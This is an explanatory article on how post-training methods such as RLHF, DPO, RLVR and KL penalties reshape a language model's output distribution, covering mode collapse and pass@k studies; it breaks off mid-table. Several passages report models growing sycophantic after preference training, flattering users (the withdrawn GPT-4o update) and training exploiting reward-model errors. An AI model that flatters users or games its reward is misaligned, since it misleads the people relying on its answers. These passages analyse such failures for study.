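# How post-training steers language models toward helpful and correct outputs, and why bad outputs remain possible

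## What is a model's output distribution, and what does post-training do to it?

A large language model is a neural network trained on trillions of words to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. When a user types a prompt, the model computes a probability for each piece of text that could come next. Software picks one piece at random according to these probabilities, and the process repeats until the reply, called a completion, is finished. The model's output distribution for a prompt is the set of probabilities it gives to all possible completions.

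After this first phase of training, the network is a base model, which does little besides predict text. Post-training is all the later training that turns it into an assistant. It moves probability toward helpful and correct answers but leaves some on false, harmful and nonsensical ones, and the amount left varies greatly between prompts.

### From tokens to whole completions

Models work in tokens, which are chunks of text, often a word or part of a word. A fixed procedure called the tokenizer cuts text into tokens. The most common kind, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and merges pairs according to a list of rules. The cuts can look odd. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, "thanks" is a single token but "Thing" splits into "T" and "hing" (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*).

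At each step the model takes the prompt and the completion so far, and gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary and to the event that the text ends here. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities along the way:

p(completion | prompt) = p(t₁ | prompt) × p(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × … × p(end | prompt, t₁ … tₙ)

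A completion's probability is the product of its token probabilities, which shrinks quickly as the completion gets longer. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.9, the completion would have a probability of 0.9²⁰⁰, or about 7 in ten billion. Even an ordinary answer is therefore very improbable word for word. What matters in practice is the total probability of the many answers that make the same point in different words. For most purposes, it is easier to ignore individual tokens and treat the model as one distribution over whole texts, as *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) does.

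### Why no token gets a probability of zero

The last layer of the network produces a score for each token, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For token k with score z_k:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The exponential of any number, even a very negative one, is greater than zero. Dividing the exponentials by their sum makes them add up to one without making any of them zero. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 5, 2 and −5, their exponentials are about 148.4, 7.4 and 0.007, which gives probabilities of about 0.953, 0.047 and 0.00004. The third token would come up about once in 23,000 draws. Lowering its score would make it rarer, but no finite score would reduce its probability to zero. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) calls such a distribution dense. Some sampling settings cut off the least probable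 tokens before the draw, but they correct the distribution from outside the model.

Giving every string a probability above zero was once a design goal. Early language models counted word sequences, so a sequence missing from the training text got a probability of zero. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* (1990s) explains that a speech recogniser that gives "Moby read a book" zero probability will get the sentence wrong whenever someone says it. Researchers therefore "smoothed" their models by hand to keep every string above zero. *On Architectures for Including Visual Information in Neural Language Models* (2019) points out that softmax made this step unnecessary.

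Vieira and colleagues point out that the tokens "Th" and "ing" also spell "Thing", but the tokenizer never encodes the word that way, so this spelling never appears in the training data. The model still gives it a positive probability. Even a string as short as "Hello, world" has hundreds of such alternative spellings, each with a small positive probability. A model that cannot assign zero probability to sequences absent from its training data will not assign zero to insults or wrong dates, which appear there many times.

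### Modes and the tail

Suppose that, before any training on rewards, three kinds of completion share the probability for the prompt "Why should I never mix bleach and ammonia?" as follows.

| Kind of completion | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The mixture gives off chloramine gases, which injure the lungs. | 0.50 |
| Confidently false | The two neutralise each other, so the mixture no longer cleans anything. | 0.30 |
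| Harmful | A reply that urges the reader to use the gas on a neighbour. | 0.20 |

The numbers are invented, and much rounder than real ones would be. Each row is a mode, which here means a group of similar completions, whatever their combined probability. (Statisticians usually use the word for a peak of a distribution.) In this example, the most probable single answer, called the top answer, would normally come from the correct group. But a user who asked many times would still get a false answer in about three cases out of ten and a harmful one in about two.

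False and harmful completions are different problems. The false reply in the table gets the chemistry wrong, but a reader who believes it will still avoid mixing the contents of the two bottles. The harmful reply is dangerous because of what it encourages someone to do, even if every detail in it is accurate.

An absurd completion, such as "Because ammonia is Tuesday's brother-in-law," fails in another way because it isn't an answer at all. Such replies are in the tail, the region of completions that are very improbable even taken together. The table leaves them out because they would not change the second decimal place. No sharp line separates a small mode from the tail, but a probability of 0.20 is far too high for the tail.

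### What a base model learns from its text

Training a base model repeatedly raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text, whether or not that text is true or decent. The text a model learns to produce therefore depends on what people wrote and on which of that writing the developers kept.

Few developers publish those choices, but the Allen Institute for AI does, and its Olmo 3 models are the best-documented recent example. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a main training mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, of which 76.1% come from web pages, 13.6% from academic documents, 6.9% from program code and 0.04% from Wikipedia and Wikibooks. A blocklist removed spam and adult sites from the web data, and further rules removed documents that were too short, too repetitive, full of symbols or not in English. These steps cut 252.6 billion documents to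 38.8 billion. After removing duplicates, the developers used a classifier to score each remaining page for quality, but none of these filters checked whether a page was true.

Filtering doesn't remove all the abuse either. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala et al., 2025) used GPT-4 Omni to sort three million web pages into safe, topical (such as a news report about violence) and toxic. The toxic share was 4.1% in Common Crawl, the raw web archive that most developers draw on, compared with 2.1% in C4 and 3.9% in FineWeb, two cleaned-up datasets. These figures are rough. On 491 pages that experts had labelled by hand, the same method caught 79% of the toxic pages, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. The method covers hate, sexual content, crime, self-harm and misinformation, but not honest mistakes or fiction, which probably make up far more of the web.

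Mendu and colleagues then tested what base models do with such material. They took 10,376 snippets from web pages, cut each at the point most likely to provoke a toxic continuation, and had six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families continue them. The continuation was toxic in 76% of cases when the opening was toxic, and in about 12% when it was not. The researchers chose the snippets to provoke toxicity, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. But the models always took the single most probable next token, so these continuations did not come from the tail of the distribution. A text predictor is correct to continue a hateful page this way, because such pages usually go on being hateful.

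A base model's output distribution usually also contains the right answer, alongside worse text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model continues with George W. Bush, then drifts off topic to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answers the same prompt with Bush and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

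Base models and assistants are now less distinct than that comparison suggests. Before any post-training, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, of which about 6% was instructions with answers and about 8% was worked-out reasoning. A base model can pick up habits directly from such data. In one trial, they added chat data containing the special markers that separate the turns of a conversation, and the model began to emit the markers in its own output. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the markers kept the grading software from reading the answers. When they replaced the markers in the data with ordinary text, the model scored 46.

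### The stages of post-training

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict the answers. Lambert stresses that the training objective is the same as the base model's, except that only the answer's tokens count, so the model learns to produce replies rather than imitate users. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, used roughly 10,000 examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which repeats most of the Olmo 3 procedure, reports that the procedure uses 2.1 million. Since probabilities must add to one, raising the probability of the demonstrated answers slightly lowers the probability of everything else, though no example marks a particular completion as bad.

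Preference training supplies that negative signal. In RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes two or more completions for a prompt and people choose the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each completion a score r, and the usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first:

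P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

Equal scores mean each completion has an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points gives the higher-scoring one about an 88% chance. Annotators don't always agree on which completion is better; Korbak and colleagues cite agreement rates of 68% in one well-known project and 72% in another, InstructGPT. In the last step of RLHF, the model writes completions, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a KL penalty that grows as the distribution moves away from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred completion relative to the rejected one.

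The third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. Tülu 3, which introduced the name in 2024, used about 10,000 prompts for this stage. Developers have since made it much larger, but post-training as a whole is still the smaller part of the work in the published cases. Post-training took about 9 out of 56 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model.

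Few developers now follow the three stages exactly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF in production as a process that developers repeat with new data and new reward models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that developers who train models for reasoning and agent work often skip preference training. Lambert describes a newer pattern in which developers train several specialist models (nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then train one final model to reproduce all their skills.

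These recipes mostly work on behaviour that the model already shows at least sometimes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes preference training as reweighting completions that supervised fine-tuning has already made reachable. *What Broke & Why* makes a similar point about reinforcement learning, which cannot reward an attempt that the model never makes. For the bleach prompt, training changes the probabilities of the same three kinds of completion.

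They do not always change in the intended direction. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 through its training stages and measures how often it agrees with users out of mere compliance. The rate more than doubles after DPO, and RLVR does not bring it back down. The likely source is 125,000 of the preference pairs, in which the developers paired a preferred answer from a large model with a rejected one from a model about fifty times smaller, assuming that the large model's answer was better. Training on these pairs alone produced more sycophancy than training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged.

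### Possible, frequent, impossible to remove

People who warn about bad outputs, and people who dismiss the warnings, often run three claims together.

One claim is that a bad output is possible. This is true of any model that uses softmax, before or after post-training, because softmax gives every output a nonzero probability and post-training changes only the scores that go into it. But the claim is almost uninformative, because the reply about Tuesday's brother-in-law is possible in the same sense, and so is a flawless proof of a theorem that nobody has yet proved.

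A bad output can be possible without being frequent. A harmful mode with a probability of 0.20 appears in about one in five replies, while one with a probability of 0.0002 appears in about one in 5,000. Only measurement can distinguish these cases, and the results apply only to the prompts tested, because each prompt has its own output distribution.

Some bad outputs can be removed completely. Vieira and colleagues reduce the probability of their impossible spellings to exactly zero by discarding any sample that contains one, or by blocking the offending tokens at each step. This works because a short program can recognise every such spelling. No program can recognise every falsehood or harmful suggestion, so removing those would require training to take the behaviour out of the network itself. A low probability on one prompt is weak evidence that training has done so. Training might lower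 the probability of the harmful reply about bleach from 0.20 to 0.0001 on that prompt, yet the model might still produce it at a high rate when the question is worded differently.

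## Can reward training bring the probability of a bad answer to zero?

Reward training, which covers RLHF and RLVR, usually includes a KL penalty. With this penalty, even a perfect training run would leave every completion with a probability above zero. But that probability can be negligible for an answer that scores clearly lower than others. When bad answers stay common enough to notice, a reward that scored them too high or a training run that rarely sampled them is a more likely cause than the penalty.

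### The objective and its optimum

For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the probability of completion y before reward training, p(y) its probability afterwards, and r(y) its reward. Korbak and colleagues write the objective, the quantity that training tries to maximise, in this form:

J(p) = Σ_y p(y) r(y) − β × KL(p, p₀)

The first term is the average reward of the completions that the trained model writes. The second is the KL penalty. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

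KL(p, p₀) = Σ_y p(y) log( p(y) / p₀(y) )

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows as the new model favours completions that the starting model rarely wrote. Developers choose β, a positive number that sets how much extra reward must come from a given departure to make it worthwhile. The distribution that maximises J is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Training multiplies each completion's old probability by exp(r/β), then divides by Z, the sum of all these products, so that the new probabilities add up to one.

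*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to one, so the derivation adds that constraint with a multiplier λ, differentiates with respect to p(y) and sets the result to zero:

r(y) − β × ( log( p(y)/p₀(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solving for log p(y) gives log p₀(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant, and exponentiating gives the formula. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that no other distribution does equally well by rewriting the objective as J(p) = β log Z − β × KL(p, p*). Only the second term depends on p. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions match, so J reaches its maximum only at p*.

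Softmax makes p₀(y) positive for every completion, and the exponential of a finite number is positive, so their product is positive too. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, state this as a theorem: if the starting distribution gives every option some probability (full support), so does the optimum. The penalty contributes the term −β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) to the derivative above, and this term grows without limit as p(y) approaches zero. Giving a completion back a tiny amount of probability therefore always raises the objective more than its bad reward lowers it, unless that reward is minus infinity.

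### The bleach example with numbers

Suppose that each of the three kinds of answer to the question about bleach and ammonia is a single completion with a single score, and that β is 0.5. The reward model gives 2 to the correct answer, 2 to the confidently false one and −1 to the harmful one.

| Kind of completion | Before | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | 2 | 54.6 | 27.30 | 62.5% |
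| Confidently false | 0.30 | 2 | 54.6 | 16.38 | 37.5% |
| Harmful | 0.20 | −1 | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.06% |

The products add up to 43.7, which is Z. The harmful answer drops from one reply in five to about one in 1,600. The false answer becomes more common because this reward model scores it the same as the correct one. The two split the probability that the harmful answer lost, in proportion to their original probabilities.

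Changing β changes the fate of the harmful answer a great deal. Its share is 5.3% at β = 2, 1.2% at β = 1 and about 2 in 100 trillion at β = 0.1. The false answer hardly responds, and its share never rises above 37.5%, but it approaches that figure as β falls and stays there. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give the reason in a formula for the ratio between any two completions a and b, from which Z cancels:

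log( p*(a)/p*(b) ) = log( p₀(a)/p₀(b) ) + ( r(a) − r(b) )/β

If two completions have equal rewards, the last term drops out for any β, and the optimum keeps the starting model's ratio between their probabilities. If the rewards differ, a small β turns a small difference in reward into an enormous change in that ratio. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by more than 10⁴³ in favor of the completion with the higher reward.

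At that setting, the harmful answer about bleach would have a probability with some 1,300 zeros after the decimal point, so nobody would ever see it. The theorem about full support is therefore correct but explains almost nothing about the bad outputs of real models, at least where developers use so weak a penalty and those outputs receive lower rewards. The explanation must lie in the rewards or in the gap between the optimum and what training reaches.

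### When the reward is wrong

The example optimistically assumed that the two answers score equally. Suppose annotators slightly prefer the false answer, perhaps because it sounds more reassuring, and the reward model gives it 2.5. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that half-point lead means about 62% of people would choose it over the correct answer. The false answer then ends up with 62% of the probability at β = 0.5 and 98.9% at β = 0.1, so with the lower β the model almost always gives the false answer even though annotators only slightly prefer it.

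The ratio formula also predicts that the two answers are equally probable at β ≈ 0.98 in this example, and that any weaker penalty makes the false answer more probable. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in a small simulation with two good answers, where the higher-scoring one was initially rarer. The formula predicted that the more probable answer would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and in the optimised distribution it switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

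Reward models misjudge answers for several reasons. Korbak and colleagues describe them as proxies for what people want, limited by how well they fit the human comparisons and prone to scoring some inputs too high. Because training optimizes for high scores, it can find these inputs. The comparisons are also unreliable. In two well-known projects, researchers agreed with their annotators 77% and 63% of the time, and most projects recruited annotators from only one or two regions of the world. Rewarding answers that please users encourages flattery, as happened with the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025, and giving no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing.

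Errors in reasoning can be hard for a reward model to detect. Juneja and colleagues trained a generator to insert mistakes into correct mathematical solutions, and trained a reward model against it to catch them. One problem concerned a die whose faces change after the first roll. Early in training, the generator miscounted the odd numbers. After 3,000 steps, it calculated the right probability for each of two cases, then took their plain average and got 1/4. Because the cases are not equally likely, it should have used a weighted average, which gives 2/9. The mistake is easy to miss because every calculation was right. In another problem, a competing reward model accepted a solution that cancelled the factor x − 1 at x = 1, which means dividing by zero.

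Replacing the reward model with a program removes only some of these errors. Juneja and colleagues list a failure case in which a proof of an inequality reaches the right conclusion by applying a theorem outside the range where it holds. A program that compared only the conclusion with the known answer would give that proof full reward. Under the formula, that proof and a valid one would then have the same relative probabilities as in the starting model.

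### Dropping the KL penalty

Setting β to zero leaves only the average reward to maximize. Korbak and colleagues show that the optimal model then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring completion, or on the tied ones if several share the top score. They call this distribution collapse. In the bleach example, the harmful answer would then have a probability of exactly zero.

The probability of the false answer might not fall to zero. The false answer ties with the correct one for the top score, so the average reward is the same however the model divides probability between them, and a model that always gave the false answer would also be optimal. In practice, exact ties are rare. A model that maximized average reward would then put all its probability on the highest-scoring wording, and every user would receive that answer word for word.

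Korbak and colleagues argue that training a model to write only one text is undesirable even with a perfect reward function, because the model loses its fluency, its variety and any useful measure of its own uncertainty. They cite earlier work that found this problem in translation, summarisation, story writing, dialogue and code. The KL penalty prevents it, but also keeps the probability of any output from reaching zero.

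No network with a softmax output can reach this optimum anyway, because finite scores never produce a probability of zero. The average reward can keep getting closer to its maximum as training continues, but it will never reach it.

It also creeps more and more slowly. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a stripped-down model that chooses from a list of outcomes through softmax and follows the exact slope of the average reward. The score of each outcome changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage, where the advantage is its reward minus the current average. For the bleach example, the average reward at the start is 1.4:

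| Kind of completion | Probability | Advantage | Rate of change of its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 | +0.6 | +0.30 |
| Confidently false | 0.30 | +0.6 | +0.18 |
| Harmful | 0.20 | −2.4 | −0.48 |

By the time the harmful answer's probability has fallen to 0.001, its advantage is about −3, but its rate of change is only −0.003, 160 times weaker than at the start. Under this equation, each further halving of its probability takes about twice as long as the one before. Sinha and colleagues study how good answers crowd each other out and do not draw this conclusion about bad ones, but it follows from the same equation. Practical algorithms rescale their steps and would run at a different pace, but they still learn most from what the model writes most often.

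### What training never samples

The analysis above assumes that training uses the exact average over all completions. Real training estimates it from a few samples. For example, *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) used five completions per prompt to train models on mathematics problems. With five samples, the harmful answer about bleach has a 67% chance of appearing when its probability is 20%, but only a 0.3% chance once its probability has fallen to 0.06%. Many algorithms, such as the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), score each completion against the average of its own group. If all five completions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update for that prompt.

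Rarer completions escape almost entirely. A completion with a probability of one in ten million has the following chance of appearing at least once in a million samples:

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.095

The chance of sampling the completion at least once during training is about 10%. If it is not sampled, it is never scored and cannot be penalised. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30 million samples for that one prompt. A service that received the prompt 100 million times would return the completion about ten times.

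Training still affects completions it never samples. Raising the probability of good completions lowers the probability of all the others. The network also uses the same weights for every completion, so penalising one threatening reply probably makes similar ones less likely, including many that were never sampled. This generalisation is the main reason post-training works as well as it does. But it depends on which completions the network represents as similar, and no term in the objective measures the result on completions that were never sampled.

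Lambert suggests that a related effect explains why reinforcement learning makes models forget less than supervised fine-tuning does. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to cover all the demonstrated answers, which can draw probability away from older behaviour. Reinforcement learning only needs to put probability on some high-reward region, so it can move a new mode toward the target and leave the old one alone. Unwanted behaviour that the rewards do not affect would presumably persist for the same reason.

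Training also departs from the formula because nobody can compute the KL penalty exactly. The penalty is a sum over all possible texts, so training programs estimate it from the sampled completions. Shah and colleagues compared two common estimates, each placed either in the reward or directly in the loss, which is the quantity the algorithm minimises. Only one of the four combinations pushes the model in the correct direction on average. GRPO popularised a different one, so training with GRPO's version does not optimise the objective that developers write down.

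They then used these variants to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Two of the three faulty combinations produced unstable or collapsing runs. The third, GRPO's, trained stably, but the correct combination gave better results, both on mathematics and on college science questions that the training had not covered. The formula for the optimum is therefore a good guide to the direction in which reward training pushes a model, but it poorly predicts the exact probability that the finished model assigns to a bad answer.

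### Aiming for exactly zero

A developer can also define a target in which forbidden text has no probability at all. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never swear:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × b(y) / Z

Here b(y) is an indicator that equals 0 for forbidden text and 1 for everything else. (Their paper reverses these values, giving 1 to text that contains a curse, which would define a system that produces only text with curses.) The target is the earlier optimum with a reward of minus infinity for forbidden text and the same finite reward for all other text. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) points out that this is the only method that keeps the relative probabilities of all permitted texts.

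If b forbids only the harmful answer about bleach, the target is 62.5% correct, 37.5% false and 0% harmful. Reward training with β = 0.5 came within a tenth of a percentage point of these percentages. Giving the harmful answer a probability of exactly zero doesn't remove the false answer. To forbid that one too, b would need a way to detect that it is false, and a detector built from the same reward model would fail to flag it.

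The quality of the detector therefore matters more than the form of the target. Suppose a detector catches 95% of harmful answers and never flags anything else. It leaves 1.2% harmful answers when used on the original distribution, and about one in 32,000 on the distribution after reward training, provided it still catches 95% of those that remain. That assumption is optimistic, because if the detector and the reward model tend to miss the same kinds of harmful answers, the detector will also miss most of those that survive training.

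Even with a perfect detector, the model may be unable to represent the target. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) proves that models which write one token at a time cannot in general attain it, so fine-tuning alone cannot either.

Giving the first token the right probability is difficult because the model would have to compute what share of all the texts that could follow it are permitted. The same is true of every later token.

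Rejection sampling gets around this from outside the model, by discarding each forbidden completion and trying again. The completions it keeps follow the target exactly, but each answer takes about 1/G attempts, where G is the probability that a completion is permitted. For the bleach prompt, G is 0.8, so an answer takes about 1.25 attempts. If only one completion in a thousand were permitted, it would take about a thousand.

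Blocking forbidden tokens during generation takes less computation but distorts the distribution. A model that has already written "You are a complete" will finish with a different insult if the software blocks the first one, whereas the target distribution would make such sentences less likely from the first word. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) speeds up the exact method by recording rejected outputs so that it never draws the same one twice. *Guaranteed Generation* first trains the model toward the target, which makes rejections less frequent, and then filters out the remaining failures.

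### The dispute over mode collapse

Researchers disagree, partly over terminology, about whether reward training with a KL penalty makes a model's answers less varied. In a corollary to their theorem called "Avoidance of Mode Collapse", Juneja and colleagues conclude that every option keeps some probability, so the model cannot end up with a single answer. GX-Chen and colleagues (ICLR 2026) start from the same formula and conclude that the objective is designed to produce mode collapse.

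Both are right by their own definitions of collapse. Juneja and colleagues define it as some options having a probability of zero. GX-Chen and colleagues say a distribution avoids collapse only if all high-reward answers have a high probability. If a good answer is 10⁴³ times less probable than its rival, the distribution has collapsed by the second definition but not by the first, and only the second describes something a user could notice.

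GX-Chen and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, usually 1, which the model had favoured from the start. The formula does not fully explain this, because with equal rewards the optimum keeps the original ratio of 1s to 2s rather than eliminating one of them.

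Sinha and colleagues offer an explanation for that extra step. In their equation, each outcome's update is multiplied by its current probability. At the start of the bleach example, the score of the correct answer rises at 0.30 and that of the false one at 0.18, although both earn the same reward, so whichever is more probable pulls further ahead. This happens only if some other answer earns a lower reward. If every outcome earned the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and only chance could move the outcomes' probabilities apart.

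The argument that collapse is inevitable holds for reward training without a KL penalty. Adding a penalty does more than oppose the pressure toward collapse, because the objective is no longer the average reward alone. The new objective has a unique optimum, at which every answer the starting model could give keeps a nonzero probability. With a weak penalty, a real training run may still not stay near that optimum.

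Researchers also disagree about whether the direction of the KL divergence causes models to lose variety. The reverse form, which standard training uses, lets a model ignore part of its target, while the forward form heavily penalises leaving any part out. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, attribute the loss to the reverse form, and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also trace it to the choice of divergence. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual intuition comes from fitting a simple curve with one peak to a target with two, and that a flexible model can match both peaks under either form.

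*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives an example that supports them. If the reward is β × log(target/p₀), the exponential in the formula cancels p₀ and the optimum is exactly the target, with both of its peaks. The method in *Beyond Mode Collapse* improved solution quality on a set of combinatorial problems from 40.1% to 43.9%. But it also gave the model a new target that shares probability among all the good solutions in a group, so we can't tell whether the direction of the divergence caused the gain.

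### How variety can disappear while bad answers stay

Collapse removes answers that score slightly lower or come up less often, whether or not they are good. Suppose there are two correct answers about bleach, a short one with a probability of 0.30 and a reward of 2.0, and a more detailed one with a probability of 0.20 and a reward of 1.9. The false answer still has a probability of 0.30 and a reward of 2.0, and the harmful one still has 0.20 and −1. At β = 0.02, the optimum gives 49.9% to the short correct answer, 49.9% to the false one and 0.2% to the detailed correct one. Training has nearly eliminated a good explanation because its reward was 0.1 lower, and has raised the false answer's probability from 30% to almost half.

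In this calculation, the probability of the harmful answer falls almost to zero. In a real run, it would stop falling much earlier, once the answer became too rare to sample. The answer may also remain common on other prompts if the model never produced it there during training, since the scorer then had no chance to penalize it. A model can therefore answer a training question almost the same way every time and still be prone to harmful answers on other prompts.

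Methods that restore variety are still affected by the scorer's mistakes. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of rare answers that pass a chosen quality threshold, so that all passing answers become equally probable. In their test with the numbers 1 and 2, many runs produced both almost equally often. In the original bleach example, with a threshold of 2, this method would raise the false answer's probability from 37.5% to 50%, because that answer also passes.

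Sinha and colleagues instead divide each reward by the outcome's current probability, which makes the final probabilities proportional to the rewards. On a small grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the corrected version found all four. The correction requires non-negative rewards and is more sensitive to small errors in them. If the correct and false answers each earned 1 and the harmful one earned 0.1 by mistake, the harmful answer would end up in about 4.8% of replies.

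## Does post-training add correct answers or make existing ones more frequent?

Post-training does both, and the balance depends on the training method, the model and the difficulty of the task. In most tests so far, reinforcement learning has mainly raised the frequency of correct answers that the starting model already gave occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. The drawback is that other correct answers that used to turn up occasionally become too rare to find. Distillation, which trains a model on the output of a stronger one, has more often added new correct answers.

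### What pass@k measures

Let p be the probability that a single completion solves a given problem. The probability that at least one of k independent completions solves it is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.1, the model has a 10% chance with one attempt and a 97% chance with 32, since 1 − 0.9³² ≈ 0.97. Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n completions, count the c correct ones and work out how often a random selection of k would include a correct one:

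pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Two successes in 128 attempts give an estimated 1.6% chance of success in one attempt and a 75% chance of at least one success in 64. Benchmark scores average these estimates over many problems.

Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any given attempt, and post-training raises this to nearly 100% on six of them and lowers it to nearly zero on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves about 60% of the problems, while the base model solves 10% on average. With nine attempts per problem, the base model averages 61%. With 32 attempts, it averages 97%, while the trained model still solves about 60%.

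Plotting both models' pass@k against k therefore tests the sharpening claim. If training only moves probability onto answers the base model already gave, the base model should catch up as k grows. If training adds answers, the trained model should keep its lead at large k. The test shows only whether the base model finds an answer within a certain number of attempts. It can't show that the answer was impossible before training, because softmax gives every answer some probability. An answer with a probability of one in a million would turn up in about one of every 7,800 runs of 128 attempts, so in practice the base model is very unlikely to produce it.

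### The result that opened the debate

The debate began when Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models solved more problems when allowed a few attempts at each, but the base models solved more when allowed many. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, summarise the crossing point as tens to hundreds of attempts for models with 7 billion parameters or more. Many researchers had assumed that reinforcement learning teaches language models new ways to reason, as it teaches game-playing programs new strategies.

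Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base models were to write the trained models' reasoning, and concluded that the base models could already produce it. The range of problems a model could solve often shrank as training went on. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, and none came close to making the model reliably solve on the first attempt every problem that the base model could solve in many attempts. Distillation did extend the range, because it introduced reasoning patterns from the teacher model.

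According to Rath and colleagues, Yue's team raised the trained model's temperature, a setting that makes improbable tokens more likely, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. The gap at large k narrowed but did not close, which suggests that less varied sampling was not the only cause.

### Fourteen models before and after post-training

These results came from mathematics and programming, where base models are trained on a great deal of relevant text. Their training text includes far fewer agent tasks, in which a model calls tools and reacts to the results over several turns, so post-training should have the most to add there. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14 pairs of open models from the Gemma 4, Ministral 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5 families. Each pair consisted of a base model and its post-trained counterpart, with 3 to 35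 billion parameters.

Each model made 128 attempts at every task in three benchmarks. BFCL has 200 tasks that require sequences of tool calls, and ACEBench contributed 770 similar tasks. WebShop is a simulated shop with 1,000 products, where the model searches and clicks to make a purchase. An attempt at one of its 500 tasks succeeded only if the purchase fully matched the request. Grading in all three depends on the model's actions, so a model can't pass by guessing a final answer.

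The largest Gemma model, gemma-4-31B, shows the pattern most clearly. On WebShop its results over 128 attempts changed as follows.

| Outcome over 128 attempts | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved every time | 0.0% | 26.0% |
| Solved sometimes | 87.6% | 30.0% |
| Never solved | 12.4% | 44.0% |

The post-trained model was about twice as likely to succeed on the first attempt, but the base model overtook it after about three attempts. Out of 500 tasks, the base model solved 165 at least once that the post-trained model never solved, while the post-trained model solved only seven that the base model never did.

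Across all the models, the picture is more mixed than the paper's headline figure suggests. Oh and colleagues summarise each comparison in a number they call the sharpening tax. For a budget of K attempts, they first calculate how much a model gains from retries:

S(K) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ_k (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1), with k running from 1 to K − 1

The tax is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's. At 128 attempts, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. The tax can be positive even when the post-trained model solves more tasks. On BFCL, it was positive for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma pair, although the base model solved 47% of tasks at least once and the post-trained model solved 74%. The post-trained model solved most of its tasks on every attempt, so retrying helped it very little.

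By a direct count of solved tasks, the base model led at 128 attempts in 26 of the 42 combinations. Some of these leads are tiny, so the next table counts a lead only where the paper's 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

| Benchmark | Base model solves more | Post-trained model solves more | No clear difference |
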